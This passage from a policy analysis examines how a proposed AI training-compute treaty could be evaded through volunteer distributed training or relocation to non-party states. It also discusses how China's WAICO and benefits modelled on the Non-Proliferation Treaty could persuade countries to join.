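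A ban could still help a treaty by slowing improvement in volunteer training. INTELLECT-1 stopped for more than eight minutes to exchange each update, while Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, needed 70 seconds. Another few years of open research could make volunteer training much more efficient.

The ban would affect companies too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large firms that link their own distant data centres. Google and Meta have done much of the research, partly to cope with hardware failures and make use of older chips. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects firms to build larger single sites first, so they would lose little in the short term. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also rule out any training run big enough to need several data centres. University researchers and volunteers would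 lose a field of work, and in the United States they could challenge the ban as a restriction on scientific speech.

### Why volunteers are easier to find than states

A volunteer project has to tell strangers how to join. The Covenant-72B project recruited participants through Bittensor, a public blockchain that rewards people for contributing computing. Using the blockchain's records, the researchers counted at least 70 participants over the run. Inspectors could read the same records or join the project.

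Two volunteer training runs relied on a few services that a government could shut down. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage provided by the American company Cloudflare, and Pluralis operated the server that admitted newcomers to its run. Organisers could switch to services in a country outside the treaty, but they might lose contributors with each move. Even without a ban, Covenant-72B had fewer participants than its team expected, and the team had to extend the training schedule.

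The record so far gives little support to the claim, made in a Fair Observer article, that independent contributors may prove harder to beat than any nation-state because they can draw on computers wherever people live. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have about the same total rated speed as 18 H100s. The MIRI draft would therefore have required each participant to register even without joining the others.

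Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular idea of volunteer training, since most of its 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics cards. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second:

6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

The network does roughly as much work as 26 H100s running at the speed of DeepSeek's chips. At this rate, it would need more than three and a half years to reach MIRI's cap. Thousands of home computer owners would have to join before the project could come close to even a low cap, and a project that size would be impossible to hide.

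Open training also creates a problem for release rules. Every participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model, and the project put versions on Hugging Face while training continued. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* announced the first of these. A review at the end of training would have come too late, because anyone who joined already had the weights. Before approving such a run, the verification body would have to decide whether the model may become public. It would have no trained model to test, so it would have to rely on the planned compute and training data, and leave a wide safety margin.

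Pluralis wants to keep the finished model inside the network. Each participant holds only one stage of the model, and a related method is meant to prevent anyone from extracting the full weights. The public could then use a strong model that nobody had published and no owner could withdraw. A release rule that covered only downloadable files would not apply to such a model, so drafters should treat a model as released once no identifiable owner can shut it down. The problem was smaller in the first run because Pluralis's own servers saved copies of the model.

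A state that trained a model in secret would not need this publicity. It could assign its own engineers and punish anyone who talked. Rahman rates whistleblower schemes low against states because one country's scheme cannot easily reach insiders who work for another government. Even if the state could afford a large data centre, it would spread the work across several sites to avoid notice, and it could connect them with private cables. Such a project would endanger the training cap, but the release rule would rarely apply to it, since a government that had secretly broken the treaty would not usually want to publish the evidence.

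### Moving to a country outside the treaty

Developers could also move to a state that has not joined the treaty, much as some encryption programmers worked abroad in the 1990s. They could take their expertise, code, training data and the weights of any models they had already trained. Their main difficulty would be getting chips, because members would refuse to sell them to that state and would stop their own cloud companies from renting them out.

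How much this mattered would depend on the chips already in the country and on the size of the model. Suppose a team moves to a state with 1,000 H100s that run at the speed of DeepSeek's chips:

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| At the MIRI cap | 10²⁴ | 5 weeks |
| Kimi K3, if it used as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimate | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |

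Chip controls would keep this team well behind the frontier but would not stop it from training a model that every member had banned. Under a low cap, members would therefore have to worry about countries with quite small stocks of chips.

Some evidence exists on how AI developers respond to rules they dislike, but those rules are much weaker than a training cap. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but released them elsewhere. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after US officials began looking into an American investment in it. It probably moved more to gain access to foreign money and customers than to escape safety rules. Some Chinese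 companies have stayed in China but moved their computing abroad by training on American chips in other countries' data centres, a practice the US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop.

These cases suggest that large companies would rather withhold a product or move some of their computing than leave altogether. A company that left to escape the treaty could expect to lose most of its customers and investors, because they would be in member states. But none of the rules in these cases prohibited a company's main business, whereas a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop frontier developers from training new models, so past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do.

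Small groups that publish models for free have less to lose by moving abroad, as do researchers whose field the treaty would close. The MIRI draft's research ban would still apply to them abroad, but a member country could punish them only if they returned, had property there, or lived in a country willing to extradite them.

The most damaging move would be by a group that took the weights of a strong closed model to a country outside the treaty. The group would not need a large training run, and it could publish the model the day it arrived without the host country breaking any commitment. Members could forbid anyone to take weights above the release threshold to a non-party, and require companies to secure them. These rules would have to apply before the cap did, because treaty negotiations could last months or years, giving developers who opposed the cap plenty of time to send a copy abroad.

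## The World AI Cooperation Organization: open models as a reason to join

If most countries joined a treaty, developers who wanted to escape it would have fewer places to go. But a country with no large AI company would reasonably ask what it gains by joining. One answer is that the treaty could let developers publish any model they train below the cap, which every member could then use for free.

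The closest real case is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. It supports open models and aims to help developing countries. WAICO is evidence of what such countries want from an international body, but because it sets no limit on training, it doesn't show what they would give up to get it.

### What the founding agreement promises

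China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and the 29 founders signed its agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance. The RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

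The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and ten African states among the signatories. Fudan University (2026) reports that Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and several others signed on 31 July, and by mid-August China counted 38 founding members. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

Anna Sytnik (2026), a Russian specialist in technology policy, explains the agreement's text in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in a council that decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation covers only civilian uses of AI. Its only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat, with no standing group of independent scientists, and members must settle disputes by consultation. The organisation could not check compliance with a training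 cap or test a model before release unless its members gave it new powers and staff.

China has presented the lack of restrictions as a reason to join. Three days after the signing, Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 states.

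China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru (2026). Many founding members had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote in the autumn. The quick growth to 38 members is weak evidence of commitment, because signing required little of those governments.

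A request from Iran gives more evidence of what members want. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official told WAICO's first summit that all countries should have affordable access to computing power and infrastructure as well as AI models. Iran can already download the leading Chinese models, but it needs chips to run them.

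### China's policy on open models

The day after the signing, Xi Jinping made four recommendations on AI in a speech in Shanghai. The first was to encourage open source, openness and sharing (People's Daily, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with listeners who took the first recommendation as a promise that Chinese companies would go on publishing their best models. Xi's second recommendation was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source also appears in a Chinese government plan from 2017, before large language models existed.

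China benefits from open models because they put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end open releases, since the government already controls the platforms where people would have to organise. A serious cyber threat to China itself seems more likely to end them. A joint American and British assessment found that leading Chinese models were well behind the frontier in cyberattack skills.

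Webster wrote in August, two months before Epoch AI reported GLM-5.3's success against Firefox. If Beijing allowed releases because Chinese models were weak at cyberattacks, that reason is disappearing. Beijing had not stopped releases by 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other parts of the Chinese government have started to attach conditions to open-source sharing. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry has linked it to compliance systems. The standards body's draft rules on releasing and reusing open models could extend China's controls to companies that publish weights without offering a public service. A treaty might also borrow the draft's text on what a developer must test and declare. But a technical standard does not have to be compulsory, and China could write one that makes releases more orderly without stopping any.

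This mixed policy makes a treaty more plausible than Xi's words on open source suggest. A release rule that banned only the most dangerous models would fit his demand for control. China would still have to give up some influence abroad, and would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

### Why free models are a poor reason to join

China's 2025 plan for AI governance, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an international public good. Economists use that term for something whose supplier cannot keep anyone from using it, and a published model fits the definition well. Countries outside WAICO already build on Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen, although Singapore was still considering its invitation to join WAICO in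 the autumn. Japan, which is not a member either, helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek's work.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty for a treaty. Suppose that:

- *M* is the value to a state of the best published model;
- *T* is the value of the best model it could train for itself if it stayed outside;
- *B* is the value of benefits that only members receive;
- *I* is the burden of inspections and paperwork.

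Outside the treaty, the state has the better of *M* and *T*. Inside, it has *M* + *B* − *I*, assuming that it cannot lawfully train anything better than the published model. If *T* is greater than *M*, it gains by joining only when:

*B* > *I* + (*T* − *M*)

If the published model is at least as good as anything the state could train, the condition is simply *B* > *I*.

The better the published model, the less a state gives up by accepting a cap and not training its own. But the model is just as useful to a state that stays out. If members receive nothing else, *B* is zero and a state never gains by joining, however good the free models are.

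This calculation omits the penalties members may impose on outsiders, mainly denying them chips, which would make staying out less attractive. It also omits the safety the treaty should bring, but a small state would get most of that whether or not it joined. Only a state with a large stock of chips could reduce the danger much by signing.

Members might try to reserve the models for themselves by writing a licence that excludes non-members or by sending the weights privately to each member government. The licence would deter few users other than large companies. Private sharing would be worse, because the weights would have to stay secret in dozens of countries. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers.

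### Benefits that members can withhold

A treaty therefore needs benefits that stop at its members' borders. The MIRI team's plan for attracting states offers some of them.

| Benefit | How members would keep it from outsiders | What a recipient could misuse | Place in MIRI's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on supervised chips | Give accounts only to members | Computing time for a banned training run | Offered, for beneficial uses |
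| Hosted use of closed models | Block customers in non-member states | The models' answers, for distillation | Not promised, though members could block outsiders |
| Help with adapting models | Send engineers and run courses only for members | Skills that also help with banned work | Partly covered by technical support for poorer states |
| Early access for defenders | Choose who may use a model before publication | Advance knowledge of software flaws | Not offered |

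Supervised chips are probably the most valuable of these, because a downloaded model does not come with computing power. Members could also withdraw the benefit quickly by closing an account. But inspectors would have to tell permitted work from a banned training run.

Hosted services could give a poor country a much stronger model than any it is allowed to download. Keeping non-members off these services would be difficult, since people can use false accounts, as Anthropic says Chinese companies did. But members would not need to block everybody, because a national health service or a bank in a non-member state could hardly run on thousands of false accounts.

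Early access loses its value once the developer publishes the model, and under a low cap there might be few new models to offer. Under the MIRI draft, access depends on the owner's consent, so a treaty that promised early access or hosted services would have to require owners to provide them.

Rival blocs already compete over benefits of this kind. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. The warning has force because the United States can withhold chips. The WAICO founders Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the five countries whose purchases of advanced chips will need new American licences. China could not threaten to withhold models that anyone can already download.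 Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution able to spread Chinese models could also ration them, but this would work only for future models that China kept closed or hosted itself.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to exchange technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

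For many years, states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could get much of the benefit of membership with fewer obligations. A member without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, while a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor from a member and accept inspections only of what it had bought. In 1992 the main exporting countries agreed to require full inspections as a condition of new sales. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons.

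An AI treaty could face the same pressure. Chip makers and cloud companies would want to sell to a large non-party with money to spend, and a government might want good relations with it for other reasons. To protect the value of membership, the suppliers would have to agree in advance that no outsider gets better terms than a member.

Article IV also shows that a benefit can persuade a state to join a treaty without ensuring that it complies. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. It later built nuclear weapons and announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state has more reason to comply if the benefits arrive gradually, and only while inspections are going well.

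### What India's 1974 test teaches about diverted aid

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in an underground nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974.

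India called its nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada rejected that description and ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never signed the treaty. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales.

An AI treaty that offered chips for "beneficial uses" would invite disputes like the one over the word "peaceful", since a program that searches hospital software for flaws can help either a defender or an attacker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this problem by banning all nuclear explosive devices for states without nuclear weapons, whatever their stated purpose. An AI treaty could likewise list prohibited uses of supervised chips, such as training runs above an agreed size or attempts to remove a model's safeguards.

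Canada could stop helping India but could not take back the reactor, which India did not shut down for good until 2010. Chips delivered to a new member would pose the same problem. A government that had received a thousand H100s and expelled the inspectors might finish a banned run within weeks, before the other members had agreed on a response. It would be safer to keep the chips in another member state and let the recipient use them over the internet. The recipient would then depend on a foreign host, so the treaty should give it a right to move its work if the host cuts it off.

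Published weights are harder to safeguard than a reactor. India needed a chemical plant to extract plutonium from reactor fuel, and inspectors can measure the fuel that enters and leaves such a plant. They have no similar checkpoint when someone fine-tunes a model on a small cluster, so treaty members can safely give away only models whose misuse they are prepared to tolerate. Stronger models would have to stay on servers that members supervise.

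### One package for a state with no frontier developer

Suppose a country of 20 million people has 200 H100s and no company able to build a leading model. The treaty uses MIRI's limits and offers four benefits:

- continuous use of 1,000 supervised H100s in another member state;
- hosted access to strong closed models on the same terms as other members;
- engineers to help adapt published models to local languages;
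- early access for its hospitals, banks and power companies.

The chips would cost the other members about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. At the rate implied by DeepSeek's figures for R1's training samples, the country's own chips could produce about 4 billion tokens a day, or 200 per person. The supervised chips would add another 1,000 per person. That would be enough to run a model in schools and clinics, but not to give everyone an assistant that works all day.

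Adapting a model would take much less computing. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens takes just under 10²² FLOP, and the country's own chips could do that in less than two days. Few countries without an AI industry have the staff to collect good text, test the adapted model and fix its mistakes, so the engineers would probably help more than extra chips.

In return, the country would register its chips, admit inspectors and give up training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For now, it would lose very little by joining, because its 200 chips would need five and a half months to reach that limit, and it could still train published models further, up to the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

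The new models that developers could publish under the treaty would also add very little at first. A model trained at the cap would be weaker than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. The table shows the country's situation over three years, assuming that training efficiency triples annually and that everyone can use the improvements. It measures each model by the compute a developer would have needed to match it at the start of the treaty. K3's figure assumes that Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3.

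| Years after the start | Kimi K3, already published | New model trained at the cap | Best model from a year's training on the country's 200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

During the first year, K3 is better than anything the country could train for itself, so the cap does not hold it back. By the second year, a new model trained at the cap is about as good as K3, but the country could train a better one by ignoring the cap and using its own chips for a year. From then on, obeying the cap keeps the country about eight months behind what it could have achieved alone. This is a modest loss, since the country would need a skilled team to get that far alone.

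A country with 1,000 chips, by contrast, could use almost eleven times the permitted compute in a year, equal to a little over two years of progress. A package that satisfies the smaller country would not be enough for this one, and the gap would widen if it bought more chips. The treaty would therefore have to increase the benefits over time, or its members would probably lose interest as the old published models fell behind.

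Better published models help only if members may use them. If a non-party releases a successor to K3 and the treaty bars companies in member countries from hosting it, joining means giving up a good free model. The hosted closed models would have to be at least as good and as cheap to make up for this.

MIRI's research restrictions would slow the improvement of new models at the cap. The country would then depend on old published models for longer, and the hosted services would become the more important part of the package. Loosening the restrictions would make the free models more useful but also more dangerous, since their abilities could keep improving under the cap.

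### Whether the bargain locks in the leaders' advantage

Under this package, the United States and China would keep their closed models, most of the world's chips and the expertise to use them. Other countries would receive a limited amount of computing power and promise not to catch up. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty permanently divided states into those that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and those that had not. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, objected at the Shanghai conference to leaving AI in the hands of "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

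A supporter of the treaty can reply that its cap would bind the leaders too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and only had to negotiate towards disarmament, whereas an AI treaty would stop American and Chinese companies from training larger models. Poorer countries are also unlikely to catch up without a treaty, because the leaders are building faster. By freezing the gap, the cap may leave them less far behind than they would otherwise be.

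The reply holds for training, but the research restrictions weaken it. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer at the MIRI cap could match GPT-5 in a little under four years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. Other countries could then lawfully catch up with the closed models of 2025. The draft restricts research to prevent this, because the same efficiency gains would eventually lead everyone to dangerous models. A treaty cannot both stop such models from spreading and let other countries gain the same abilities from published weights. If it stops the spread, the fair substitute is supervised access to the leaders' models, in amounts that the treaty obliges the leaders to provide.

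Voting rights would help only to a point. Each WAICO member has one vote, while the MIRI draft gives China and the United States a veto over every important decision. Sytnik cautions that equal votes do not give members an equal role in preparing decisions, and WAICO's agreement does not limit how much of its funding can come from one donor. A poor country might get more from a guaranteed number of chip-hours, paid for in advance, than from a vote in a council that depends on its largest member.

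A five-year agreement of the kind Finke proposes would let smaller members refuse to renew it if they never received the promised computing. States without nuclear weapons lost similar leverage in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, because they could no longer make a further extension depend on disarmament.

Smaller states would have the most influence before signing. Kazakhstan can currently seek technology from both Washington and Beijing because each wants its support. If the two powers set up a treaty together and agreed not to outbid each other, smaller states would face a single group of suppliers that controlled nearly all the advanced chips.
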